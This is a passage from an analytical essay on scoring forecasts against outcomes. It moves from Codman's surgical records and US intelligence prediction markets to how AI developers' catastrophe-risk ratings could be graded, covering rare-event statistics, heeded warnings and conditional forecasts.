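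Berwick also thought that the money at stake had grown since Codman's day. Americans were spending $650 billion a year on health care, and honest measurement would show that some of it did no good. Surgeons, drug companies, equipment makers and their shareholders would then lose income. Responsibility had also become harder to assign, because a modern operation depends on many people and machines that the surgeon doesn't control.

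Mulley (1989), in *E.A. Codman and the End Results Idea*, agreed that "knowledge is power and power threatens" but doubted that self-interest explained everything. He had tracked outcomes himself at Massachusetts General, with a team that recorded more than 6,000 intensive care admissions and learned what became of over 90% of the patients. Results from fewer than 400 people with suspected heart attacks helped to end the custom of monitoring all such patients in intensive care for at least three days. But few of the team's other findings changed practice. Adjusting for how sick the patients were proved very complicated, and many decisions depended more on what patients valued than on the odds. Some doctors therefore had some reason to doubt that outcome scoring would be worth the trouble.

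### The same threats at an AI company

The people who sign off on a developer's risk claims are in somewhat the same position as Boston's senior surgeons. Outsiders rely on them because of the posts they hold and the unreleased models they can see, and no one has compared their accuracy with anyone else's. A scored record might vindicate them, but it might also show that a junior employee or an outside tester had been right more often, and they can avoid finding out by not keeping one.

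AI companies also worry about helping rivals. Massachusetts General would not send Codman his old patients because he might keep them, and Anthropic removed much of METR's evidence in November because it might help other developers. In both cases, the evidence needed for scoring was also valuable to a competitor, which gave the institution a reasonable excuse for withholding it. Anthropic's problem is easier to solve because METR sells no AI models and can examine the evidence without using it to build one, whereas Codman was a competitor who openly wanted the patients.

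#### Selling shares

Anthropic's planned share sale adds a legal risk that Codman never faced. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the company's registration statement contained an important false statement or a misleading omission. The company generally can't avoid liability for a false statement of fact by showing that it made an honest mistake. It can therefore owe investors money if the registration statement is wrong about whether its models have reached a capability threshold.

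Courts are more lenient about opinions. A company's sincere opinion does not become false because events prove it wrong, although the company can still be liable for leaving out facts that undercut it. A developer that later marked its own "very low" estimate as a mistake would not automatically be liable. But the admission would give investors material for a complaint, so the developer's lawyers would probably want to know what benefit justified making it.

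#### The November lawsuit

On November 12, 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced AI models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

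Executives made many of those warnings in public, partly to persuade governments and the public to take the danger seriously. If the suit succeeds, their successors will have a reason to say less. But the case is too new to show how a court will treat such statements, and it concerns warnings about the future rather than records of past mistakes. The nonprofits sued Google and Meta even though neither has published anything like Anthropic's August corrections, so the case gives little support to the idea that keeping quiet about errors is safe.

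### When a record pays

A good record can also protect the person who keeps it. Codman planned to let outside surgeons operate at his hospital if they allowed his staff to examine the patient beforehand and again a year later. He meant to advertise this to patients as a way to "insure your own safety", but a dated record could also protect a careful surgeon by showing the patient's condition before the operation. An AI developer accused of recklessness could use old forecasts to show that it had looked for the danger and had usually judged it well. But only a good record offers this protection, and a company has to decide whether to start one before it knows how accurate its forecasts will be.

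Securities law can encourage disclosure too, because investors can sue over what a company leaves out. That may be one reason Anthropic amended its filing in November to say that it had met its research threshold, although METR's findings, published days earlier, could also have prompted the change. Investors mostly want to know about current risks, which a company can disclose without reviewing its old ratings.

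Insurers and others who pay the bills have a more direct interest in accuracy, because they lose money when a risk is worse than they were told. Berwick thought that the boards of organizations that pay for American health care would welcome Codman, even if other doctors would not. An insurer could charge an AI developer less if the developer's past risk claims had proved accurate, or refuse to cover a developer that kept no record of its claims.

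But payers do not always require evidence of results. In 1965 Congress let hospitals with Joint Commission accreditation qualify for payments from Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programs. Jacobs credits this decision with making accreditation central to federal health policy. It gave hospitals a powerful financial reason to meet the Commission's standards, but the Commission took more than twenty years to accept that it should examine patient outcomes.

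## Blame, vague wording and the grading of procedure

American intelligence agencies paid for some of the best research on scoring forecasts, so they can't argue, as hospitals could about scoring doctors, that nobody had shown them a fair way to do it. Between 2010 and 2020 they funded two systems for predicting world events and checking how the predictions turned out, and then made almost no use of either.

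### The market and the competition

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Suppose a contract pays $1 if North Korea tests a nuclear weapon by a certain date. If it trades at 60 cents, the price implies about a 60% chance of a test. Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen (2022) recount in *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* that a US military research agency tried to set up such a market in 2003 and quickly dropped it after a controversy about betting on national security.

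In 2010 the intelligence agencies opened a prediction market on their classified network that used points instead of money. It collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022).

The agencies' research arm, IARPA, also ran a forecasting competition from 2010 to 2015. Teams of researchers asked volunteers for the probabilities of political events and looked for the best way to combine the answers. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. It trained its volunteers to use base rates and resist common biases, put them into groups, and gave more weight to its superforecasters' answers.

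Very little of this reached the people who read intelligence reports. One interviewee told Samotin and colleagues that analysts had only ever cited the market in 10 to 20 finished estimates. Nobody they interviewed knew of any attempt to put forecasts from polls like the Good Judgment Project's into a finished report, although the agencies did circulate the project's training course. The National Intelligence Council, which produces the most prominent estimates, took over the market for a time and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA decided that running a mature system was not a research agency's job, and the market's funding ran out in 2020.

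Intelligence services do not always resist this kind of forecasting. In 2021 the council announced that it would try again with a new platform, and Ciocca and colleagues cite a British government platform, Cosmic Bazaar, as a success.

### Did the market beat the analysts?

Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, found that the market was more accurate than the agencies' own reports, which weakens the case that the agencies were right to ignore the new methods. They posted 99 forecasts from 41 well-regarded reports as questions on the market. Because the reports expressed likelihood in words, five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probability implied for each forecast. On average, the market's probabilities were 0.302 away from the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and the reports' were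 0.416 away.

Their figures also show how often events happened at each level of stated probability:

| Probability given | Events that happened, by the reports' probabilities | Events that happened, by the market's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 4 of 19 | 1 of 33 |
| 20–40% | 1 of 29 | 4 of 35 |
| 40–60% | 2 of 22 | 3 of 10 |
| 60–80% | 8 of 24 | 4 of 15 |
| 80–100% | 3 of 5 | 6 of 6 |

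The market and the reports were both poorly calibrated and greatly overestimated how often events would happen. If each forecast is treated as the midpoint of its band, the Brier score is about 0.14 for the market and 0.22 for the reports. Giving every event an 18% chance, the share that actually happened, would have scored about 0.15. So the market did about as well as a base rate that nobody could have known in advance, and the reports did clearly worse. The market also showed some ability to separate events that would happen from those that wouldn't, since all six events it put above 80% took place.

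The market's traders had more recent news than the reports contained, because the questions were usually posted at least a month after the reports were published. Stastny and Lehner doubted that this explained the market's lead in accuracy, because the lead was smallest on the questions posted latest, when the traders had the most extra news.

David Mandel, a psychologist who has studied the accuracy of intelligence forecasts, reanalyzed the data and found a more serious problem. Each reader had made a personal forecast before opening the report, and then had to set it aside and judge what the report implied. The two forecasts had a correlation of 0.52. Some correlation is natural, since the readers and the reports' writers were following the same events. But the readers whose own forecasts were most accurate also attributed the most accurate forecasts to the reports, which suggests that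 they were partly reading their own opinions into the reports.

Mandel concluded that the study had in effect compared the market with five analysts. The market had no clear advantage over them, because their personal forecasts were about as accurate as its prices. He also noted that traders choose which questions to answer, while analysts usually have to answer the ones they are given. He concluded that the study could not settle whether markets forecast better than analysts, and suggested giving the same questions to a market and to analysts working in their usual way.

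Ciocca and colleagues report that the Good Judgment Project beat the classified market by 25% to 30%. This compared two ways of pooling many people's forecasts and did not match individual superforecasters against individual analysts, though people often retell it as amateurs beating spies. Leech and Yagudin (2022) reviewed the evidence in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* and concluded that superforecasters have not demonstrably outperformed analysts who have classified information. The agencies therefore had good reason to run a larger trial, but not to assume that their analysts would lose.

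### What 25 insiders said

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 people who had produced or used intelligence, and sorted their answers under five possible obstacles to using the new forecasts. Sixty percent of the interviewees mentioned bureaucratic politics, 56% mentioned decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities, and 48% mentioned doubt or ignorance about how accurate the methods were. Only 8% mentioned difficulty of use, and only 8% mentioned that a crowd's forecast comes without an explanation.

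Bureaucratic politics covers several complaints. Some people said that no office was responsible for spreading new methods across the agencies. Another pointed out that the market gave a junior analyst's view the same weight as a senior one's, which threatened people's rank much as Codman's cards had. One interviewee speculated that mid-level officials feared the market because it would "create accounts of where they were inaccurate". Only a few of the quoted interviewees mentioned this fear, so the 60% does not measure how many analysts disliked being scored.

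One interviewee explained the lack of interest by arguing that most big foreign policy decisions don't depend on whether the chance of an event is 20% or 40%. But most of those who raised this obstacle thought a single powerful supporter could overcome it. If a senior official asked to see the crowd's forecast, analysts would have a reason to include it. Doubts about accuracy could be as basic as one former analyst's assumption that the market was for bored people who "did not have an actual job".

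The interviewers found most of these people through earlier forecasting projects or research contacts, and some interviewees suggested colleagues, so the interviewees probably favored forecasting more than the agencies did. The percentages come mainly from answers to a question about how to make new forecasting programs permanent, not about why the old ones had failed. Samotin and colleagues sorted the answers themselves, and one answer could count under several headings. Friedman and Horowitz had both argued in print for this kind of forecasting. With 25 interviewees, the difference between 60% and 48% is three people, so the order of the top three obstacles means little. But the gap between those three and the 8% figures is wide, so better software would probably not have saved the market.

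### Punishing the last mistake

Politicians and commissions tend to examine intelligence agencies' accuracy after something has gone badly wrong. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, critics said the agencies had missed connections between pieces of evidence. When American forces found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, critics said the agencies had seen connections that the evidence didn't support. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (2011), call this back-and-forth "accountability ping-pong".

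They explain the harm by separating an agency's threshold for giving a warning from its ability to tell real threats from false ones. An agency under attack for missing a threat can lower its threshold at once, which means it will miss fewer threats but give more false alarms. When critics complain about the false alarms, it can raise the threshold again. Neither change makes the agency better at judging threats. Sergeant Finley could have avoided most of his 72 false tornado alarms by issuing fewer warnings, but he would have missed more tornadoes.

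The errors that draw attention may also be poor evidence of an agency's general skill. Congress held hearings in 2011 because the agencies had not foreseen the Arab Spring, a wave of uprisings that surprised almost everyone, including the rulers it overthrew. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) argue in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that the agencies, which had no scored record, could have used one to show the committees how often they had been right about the region.

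Tetlock and Mellers think that unfair criticism discourages agencies from collecting such evidence, because a clear forecast gives critics one more thing to attack. Politicians also have reason to avoid a fair scoring system, because it would have to specify how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed attack. Few elected officials want to be on record as tolerating any chance of missing a radiological bomb in an American city.

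This account fits the two best-known failures of the period, but two cases can't show that agencies move their thresholds back and forth. To find out, researchers would need a long, scored record, which the agencies don't keep. Tetlock and Mellers also had an interest in the matter, since they were leading a team in IARPA's competition.

### Grading the procedure

The intelligence agencies do grade their analysts' work. In 2007 the Director of National Intelligence's office created a post whose staff check reports against the standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203. Under these standards, as Friedman and Zeckhauser describe them, reports should be objective, timely, free of political influence and based on all available sources. Analysts should also describe how reliable their sources are, express their uncertainty, separate facts from assumptions and consider alternative explanations.

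All of this is process review. The directive lists accuracy among its standards, but Friedman and Zeckhauser found no system for measuring it across the agencies' reports. Thomas Fingar, who oversaw analysis for the Director of National Intelligence from 2005 to 2008, wrote that there was "no mechanism to evaluate collective performance".

Following these standards probably helps, since checking sources and considering other explanations is unlikely to make analysts less accurate. But Tetlock and Mellers call the system a "massive institutional bet" on the untested theory that analysts who follow the approved procedure will be right more often. The agencies could test this by comparing managers' ratings of analysts with the accuracy of the same analysts' later forecasts. The ratings might be misleading, for example if managers gave high marks to people who agreed with them. When Tetlock and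 Mellers wrote, the agencies also taught every trainee techniques for avoiding bias, without evidence that the techniques worked.

Grading procedure suits an organization that expects blame. Analysts can earn a good grade by following every rule in the directive, but they can't control whether their forecasts come true. A good grade also provides an answer when a committee asks what went wrong. If managers graded accuracy as well, an analyst might have to explain a bad score even in a year without a scandal.

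Even forecasting can turn into a procedure. Sixty percent of the people Samotin and colleagues interviewed wanted to require analysts to mention any relevant crowd forecast and explain any disagreement with it. Others worried that analysts would treat the requirement as a formality.

### "A fair chance"

Vague wording is an older defense against blame than procedure, and it can do damage. In early 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, reviewed a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles in Cuba and overthrow Fidel Castro. They told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance of ultimate success". David Gray, the general who led the review, later said he had meant odds of about 30%, but the White House took the phrase as encouragement. The exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs that April and lost within three days. The phrase does not explain the whole disaster, because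 the Joint Chiefs had reviewed an earlier version of the plan with a different landing site. But if they had written "30%", Kennedy would at least have known what his advisers thought.

Half a century later, readers of intelligence reports still had to guess what probabilities the forecasts were meant to convey. At least two of Stastny and Lehner's readers rated the same forecast in 83 cases, and in 22 of those their estimates of the intended probability differed by 50 percentage points or more. The readers were experienced analysts, and the reports were some of the agencies' best work.

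Tetlock and Mellers illustrate the style with an invented forecast that North Korea will quite likely continue its old policies, but that a change of leader raises the possibility of a sharp shift toward either confrontation or conciliation. The writer could claim to have been right whether North Korea did nothing new, launched a nuclear attack or began economic reforms. Writing like this makes sense if critics will punish any clear mistake.

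The agencies also avoided numbers because, they said, a number would suggest more rigor than they intended and words better reflect uncertainty. Tetlock and Mellers reply that a reader who sees "quite possible" can't tell whether the writer means one chance in ten or seven in ten, and that a writer who is that unsure could give the range. They give more weight to the agencies' third reason, that many of the events being forecast are unique, with no similar past cases from which to calculate a probability. But they answer that forecasters can still state how strongly they believe something, and that over many forecasts these beliefs prove more or less reliable.

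The agencies have since become less vague. By 2007 their main estimates included a list of seven standard terms in order of likelihood, from "remote" to "almost certain". A 2015 revision of Directive 203 added numbers, so "likely" now means a 55% to 80% chance. This makes it possible to score many more forecasts, although an analyst can still write that something "might" happen or that the agencies "cannot rule out" an attack.

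### Is scoring impossible, or unwise?

Friedman and Zeckhauser collected and answered the usual objections to scoring intelligence estimates. A single estimate with a probability attached cannot be right or wrong, and some people therefore object that such estimates can't be scored. But an analyst's errors will show up over enough forecasts, just as a poker player who misjudges the odds will lose money over enough hands.

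Friedman and Zeckhauser reject the objection that an average across intelligence questions has no meaning because every question is unique. They argue that agencies need an analyst's judgment precisely because a question is new, and so need to know how good that judgment usually is. If the same question kept coming up, the agencies could look up how often the answer had been yes.

A fairer complaint is that some subjects are harder to predict than others, so an analyst may have a better Brier score only because the questions were easier. Friedman and Zeckhauser therefore advise comparing only analysts who work on similar subjects, just as nobody would compare heart surgeons with orthopedists by their patients' death rates.

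Agencies don't have to publish numerical probabilities for someone to score their forecasts. A clerk could check whether events that analysts called "likely" happened more often than those they called "unlikely". Analysts could also record a probability privately and leave the published report unchanged.

The intelligence official Abbot Smith wrote in 1969 that scoring nearly twenty years of estimates would mean reading at least 25,000 judgments. Friedman and Zeckhauser answer that four people could keep up with new judgments by each checking one a day. With a normal working week, the job would take about five people, which is still very few for agencies that spend tens of billions of dollars a year.

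Those who call scoring unwise mostly argue that it would harm analysts. Friedman and Zeckhauser accept that some analysts would score below average and that managers could misuse the results. But managers already judge analysts by weaker measures, such as how many reports they have written. An excellent analyst who gets one important forecast wrong would benefit from a record of their other forecasts. A record would also help an analyst who challenges the accepted view and turns out to be right, but who may now only get a reputation for slowing things down.

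These replies show that the agencies could score a large share of their estimates, as a Canadian program had already done. Friedman and Zeckhauser admit that some claims, such as those about what a foreign leader is thinking, may never be checkable. Their proposal is weaker where it suggests that, to save effort, analysts could log their own forecasts and later record the outcomes. An analyst who worries about blame could leave out doubtful forecasts or grade them leniently, and Codman's verdict on his own surgery suggests that even honest people judge themselves generously.

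### The case that forecasting is of little use

Some people who don't fear being scored still doubt that tracking accuracy is worth the trouble. *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*, written partly in answer to Samotin and colleagues, argues that it is self-serving for forecasters to blame bureaucracy and ignorance. Leaders who are enthusiastic about forecasting often ask the essay's author, a veteran of the Good Judgment Project, for help setting up a tournament, and the author nearly always advises against it.

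The main reason is that the questions suited to a forecasting tournament are seldom the ones leaders care about. Players want a short, indisputable question, such as whether North Korea will launch a missile that flies more than 900 miles by a certain date. A leader wants to know how worried to be about North Korea and what to do. A tournament also covers only the questions somebody thought to ask, so it won't warn of a danger nobody had noticed. Running one usually costs at least six figures, and most employees don't enjoy it. The author discloses now working on a rival product, written briefings by proven forecasters.

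Stastny and Lehner found some support for the view that a report's forecasts are not its most useful part. After reading a report, the analysts sometimes moved their own forecasts away from the report's, and in 32 of these 37 cases they became more accurate. They had apparently learned something from the report's explanation of events, a benefit that a score based only on its forecasts would not measure.

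In 2026, a former top-ranked player on the prediction site Manifold made a broader attack. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* says that donors in the effective altruism movement have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, and argues that they can't point to clearly better decisions as a result. In the comments, one reader said that prediction markets on nuclear war had helped to set the evacuation plan and emergency supplies for a conference venue. The author was not persuaded, and that benefit is small compared with the spending.

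These critics have a good explanation for why agencies let the market die. It fits what many of the interviewees said about decision-makers, and it doesn't assume that anyone was hiding from a bad score. But it is mainly a case against asking people new questions. Scoring an agency's existing estimates doesn't require a tournament, prizes or enthusiastic players, and the agency already thought those estimates worth sending to the president. The essay on tournaments also makes an exception for subjects on which people have strong reasons to mislead or are honestly mistaken because emotions are running high. It says a penalty for being wrong can be very valuable in those cases.

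### Grades and adjectives in AI

AI developers also face critics who punish opposite mistakes. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, and many researchers accused it of hype. OpenAI released the full model nine months later, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. The break-ins of 2026 exposed developers to the opposite charge, that they had not worried enough. Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" that August looks a little like an agency lowering its threshold after a missed attack, although Anthropic had also learned something new about its models.

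Outsiders who grade AI companies mostly grade procedure. The best-known scorecard is the AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. A panel of outside experts gives each company letter grades for areas such as risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and information sharing. The index also uses some results, including how models perform on safety tests. But the panel does not check which of a company's past risk claims were right, so a company with a long record of false reassurances could in principle earn an A.

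The index rests on the same assumption as Directive 203, and nobody appears to have tested whether companies with better grades make more accurate risk claims. Anthropic had the best overall grade in both 2025 editions, a C+, partly because it had published more than its rivals. The grades are still useful because they give companies a reason to publish claims that someone could later score.

AI risk claims are worded more loosely than the intelligence agencies now allow. An analyst who writes "likely" must mean between 55% and 80%, but Anthropic's "low" and "very low" have no published range. Developers would need a finer scale than the agencies', able to separate one chance in a hundred from one in ten thousand. The agencies' lowest band, "almost no chance", runs from 1% to 5%, and few people would accept a 4% chance of catastrophe as "very low".

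The objection that forecasts rarely change decisions is weaker for AI developers than for intelligence agencies. An analyst's estimate is one of many things a president may consider or ignore. But a developer cites its risk rating as part of the case for releasing a model, so by its own account the decision depends on the rating.

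## When the outcome cannot settle the claim

An AI developer could agree that its risk ratings matter and still object to scoring them against outcomes. Suppose it rates the chance of its models causing a catastrophe this year as "very low", and no catastrophe happens. That result was likely even if the true risk was ten times what the developer thought, so it is weak evidence that the rating was accurate. This is the best objection to outcome scoring in AI. Unlike fear of blame or lost income, it can be right whatever the motives of the person raising it.

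### Ten quiet years

Suppose one expert puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 10%. If the first is right, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is $0.99^{10}$, or about 0.90. If the second is right, it is $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35. Ten years without a catastrophe therefore favor the lower estimate by only 2.6 to 1. Someone who initially thought the two experts equally likely to be right would then be 72% sure of the first, and would need about 24 such years in total to reach odds of 10 to 1.

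Smaller risks are even harder to tell apart. If "low" meant 1% a year and "very low" meant 0.1%, ten years without a catastrophe would favor "very low" by 1.09 to 1, which is almost no evidence. Reaching 10 to 1 would take about 250 such years, but a single catastrophe would favor "low" by 10 to 1.

Surgeons run into this when they report that an operation has had no complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them of a simple formula. If nothing has gone wrong in $n$ operations, the 95% upper limit on the risk is about $3/n$, provided that $n$ is more than 30. The formula comes from asking which risk $p$ would still leave a 5% chance of so clean a record:

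$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A surgeon with 100 trouble-free operations can therefore rule out only complication rates above about 3%. Showing that a risk is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 uneventful trials, and *A Look at the Rule of Three* specifies that the trials must be independent. No developer has released 3,000 models. Developers have millions of conversations to count, but a conversation is a trial only if it could have led to the harm. The 133 million contractor exchanges that Anthropic left unfiltered provide little evidence about determined terrorists if hardly any terrorists took part.

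If ten years without an incident can't refute a risk estimate of 10%, they can't confirm a rating of "very low" either. A developer that uses this argument should therefore stop citing its clean record as evidence of safety. It has to base the rating on other reasons, such as what the model is unable to do.

Statisticians call a belief held before seeing the data a prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that when an event has never happened, people should state what they already know and use it, because it is "better to be candid than conservative". Supposedly neutral priors can give conflicting answers. After ten years without a catastrophe, a prior that treats every yearly risk from 0% to 100% as equally likely gives an estimate of 8.3%. Another standard neutral prior, with more weight on very low and very high risks, gives 4.5%. Neither prior uses any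 knowledge about AI. An expert who starts at 1%, with as much confidence as if they had seen one catastrophe in a century, ends at 0.9%. Nearly all of that estimate comes from the expert's prior, and process review is the right way to examine that prior.

The objection therefore holds against scoring a catastrophe rating by waiting for a catastrophe, but not against checking most of the smaller claims that support the rating. For example, Anthropic asked its staff in a survey what a model could become within three months, and checking their answers didn't require 3,000 trials.

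### Warnings that people heed

A warning can also look wrong because it led people to prevent the harm. In the 1990s, many computer programs stored years as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. Experts warned of failures in banks, power grids and hospitals, and governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Very little went wrong on January 1, 2000. A strict grader would mark the worst predictions as false, while the people who made the repairs would say their work had prevented the failures.

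Skeptics pointed out that countries such as Italy and Russia had prepared much less and also came through fairly well. That counts against the gloomier predictions, but these countries depended less on computers and could use software that others had already fixed. Systems that nobody had fixed properly provide a more direct test. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. So the bug could do harm, but a few such cases can't show how much harm it would have done without the repairs.

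The closest example in AI is GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI at first withheld. OpenAI released it in four sizes during 2019: 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August, and the full 1.5 billion in November. Many researchers had accused OpenAI of hype, but MIT Technology Review reported that some thought the initial decision to withhold it was a smart precaution.

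OpenAI used the delay to look for evidence. In August, its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* cited a study in which 72% of one group of readers found articles by GPT-2 credible, compared with 83% for real articles from The New York Times. People had picked out some of the better GPT-2 articles for the study. OpenAI wrote that malicious use of the August version could change its plan to release the largest version, but it didn't say how much misuse would be enough.

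By November, outside researchers had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had found no actual misuse. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* acknowledged that the company could not know of every threat. Its longer report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), judged that less skilled people posed a less immediate danger than OpenAI had thought, and noted that skilled groups were hard to observe. GPT-2 is therefore one of the few cases in which a developer revisited a published fear and said that part of it had been too strong.

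Several explanations still fit the nine quiet months. The delay may have prevented misuse, the model may never have been very dangerous, or people may have misused it without OpenAI noticing. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had built their own copies, so capable people didn't have to wait for OpenAI. But OpenAI knew of no public release of a full-sized copy then, so the delay may have stopped people who could only download one.

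A better test began in November, when OpenAI released the full model and the precaution ended. If misuse had remained rare over the next year, the original fear would have looked exaggerated. But the next steps OpenAI listed were about norms for publishing AI research and included no plan to count misuse. Other groups had also released larger models since August, so anyone looking for harm from GPT-2 would soon have been studying a model people had less reason to use.

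### Models that change, and mistakes nobody survives

Developers now replace models much faster. Three months after OpenAI announced Astra, the UK AI Security Institute was already reporting on Astra's successor as well. A developer can reasonably complain that by the time anyone grades a claim, the model is out of date and the safeguards have changed.

That makes the grade less useful for judging the old model, but the people and methods behind the claim usually go on to produce the next model. Weather forecasters can likewise be graded even though no day repeats. A developer can also write claims that expire when the model is withdrawn. For example, "nobody will get past this filter while the model is on sale" has a clear closing date. If the developer replaces the filter before then, a grader can close the first claim that day and open another. This requires an accurate log of changes,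 and it can't work for a model like GPT-2, which anyone could download and keep using.

The last part of the objection is about stakes. Codman could study his 141 deaths and try to do better, but nobody could study human extinction afterward or publish a record that included it. No published record of forecasts about extinction will therefore ever show a failure to predict it. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) describes existential risk as a field with extreme stakes, slow feedback and "elusive proxies" for the outcomes that matter.

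This is a strong reason not to rely on learning from the final outcome. But it also makes early information about whose judgment to trust more valuable, because people will have to act on somebody's estimate before the outcome. The evidence so far on whether smaller forecasts can provide that information is discouraging.

### How to recognize an excuse

Experts who were simply wrong also say that the outcome proves little. Philip Tetlock collected many such defenses while researching his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. The political experts in his study made predictions over almost 20 years, usually by dividing ten points among three possible outcomes. According to Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, they barely did better than someone who always gave the three outcomes equal chances.

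Many of the experts whose predictions failed said that they had almost been right. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) calls this the close-call defense and pairs it with the off-on-timing defense, which is the claim that the event will still happen eventually. Others told Tetlock that they had made "the right mistake", because it was better to be safe than sorry. A forecaster can also prepare an excuse in advance by writing "all else equal", since other conditions always change.

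Tetlock had seen this during the last years of the Soviet Union. In the *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, he recalls that liberals thought President Reagan was driving the Soviets toward a harder line, while conservatives thought the Soviet system would never change. Neither side expected Gorbachev's reforms, yet almost everyone felt that events had proved them right. *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (Tetlock, 2007) uses an older term, "outcome-irrelevant learning structure", for a situation in which nobody has to change their mind, whatever happens.

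Some of these defenses are nonetheless true. *Superforecasting on Epistemic Bait and Switch* quotes Tetlock's own warning, from a book written with Dan Gardner, against asking whether a decision turned out well instead of the harder question of whether it was good. A poker player can bet correctly and lose, and it is hard to tell that player from one who bets badly and blames the cards.

When the outcome can't settle a claim, one way to judge a defense of it is to ask whether people would accept the same defense from a rival. Collins notes that Tetlock's experts often claimed their own wrong predictions were near misses but almost never excused others for predicting something that failed to happen. In AI, someone who counts the 2026 break-ins as near-disasters should also be willing to count the times a safeguard barely worked or narrowly failed. Similarly, a developer shouldn't treat a good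 year as proof of skill if it dismisses a bad one as bad luck.

It also matters whether the forecaster stated the leeway before the outcome. A forecast of "by 2027, or 2028 at the latest" includes its leeway from the start. The State of AI Report added leeway afterward, when it counted its unfulfilled election prediction as a partial hit.

"The right mistake" can pass the same test if the forecaster says in advance how much worse a missed disaster is than a false alarm. If it is 100 times worse, warning makes sense whenever the chance of disaster is above 1 in 101, and even a long run of false alarms would not discredit the forecaster. But a grader can still score the forecasts by weighting the errors according to the stated ratio. Tetlock tried such adjustments for his "hedgehogs", experts who apply one big idea to everything. By Collins's account, none of the adjustments raised their scores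 to the level of the more flexible "foxes".

OpenAI only partly passed this test with GPT-2. It said before the final release that misuse could change its plans, and it later lowered one of its estimates. But it had not said in advance what result would show that its fear was exaggerated, so neither OpenAI nor its critics had to concede much.

### Forecasts that depend on what people do

The most direct way to grade a warning that may be heeded is to make the forecast conditional on the developer's response. An expert gives one probability of harm if the developer adds a safeguard and another if it doesn't. Once the developer has decided, a grader scores the forecast that applies and cancels the other. An expert who predicted harm only without the safeguard would then lose no points if the developer added it and no harm occurred.

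It can be a mistake to treat the difference between the two probabilities as the effect of the safeguard. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) explains this with mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic. Governments were more likely to mandate masks where many people were dying, so a forecaster who firmly believed that masks save lives could still predict more deaths with a mandate than without one.

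AI safeguards could easily produce the same confusion. Suppose half of all new models are dangerous, and extra safeguards halve the chance of harm from any model:

| | Chance of harm without extra safeguards | Chance of harm with them |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model | 20% | 10% |
| Ordinary model | 1% | 0.5% |

If developers add the safeguards to 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the ordinary ones, an accurate forecaster should expect harm from about 9% of the models with safeguards and 3% of those without. The safeguards would appear to triple the risk even though they work every time.

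Karger and colleagues avoid this problem by asking forecasters to imagine that the government adopts a policy immediately, with everything else held equal. That is the right question for someone choosing a policy, but the answer compares the real world with one that never happened, so it can't be scored against any outcome. A developer could sometimes measure a policy's effect by experiment, for instance by choosing at random which users get a new filter, but it could hardly randomize the release of a model it considers dangerous.

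### Scoring the steps toward a disaster

Another approach is to break a rare disaster into less rare steps. For someone to use an AI model in a biological attack, the model must be able to help, the attacker must get past its filters and then succeed in the laboratory, and nobody can notice in time to stop it. If each step has a 10% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is 1 in 10,000. By the $3/n$ rule, testing that figure directly would take about 30,000 uneventful trials, while putting a rough limit of 10% on each step would take only about 30 per step, or 120 in all.

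This saving depends on testing each step under the conditions the earlier ones create. An attacker who can get past the filters is probably more skilled than most people, and so more likely to succeed in the laboratory too. One fault can also defeat several safeguards at once, as Anthropic's wrong filter setting did. Multiplying the four figures as if they were independent could then make the disaster look far less likely than it is. The list of steps may also leave out the route an attacker takes.

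Accuracy on early steps may not predict accuracy on the last one. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament found no link between short-run accuracy and beliefs about extinction. Its next batch of questions resolves in 2030, when the Forecasting Research Institute hopes to learn whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views on long-term risks. That would be a more relevant test, though developers will have made many more release decisions by then.

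#### Nuclear near misses

American nuclear regulators have spent decades studying severe damage to reactor cores, which they almost never see. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up its Accident Sequence Precursor Program in 1979, after an expert review the year before. A precursor is an event that could have led to core damage if other things had also gone wrong. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) dates the program's start to the summer of 1979, shortly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island.

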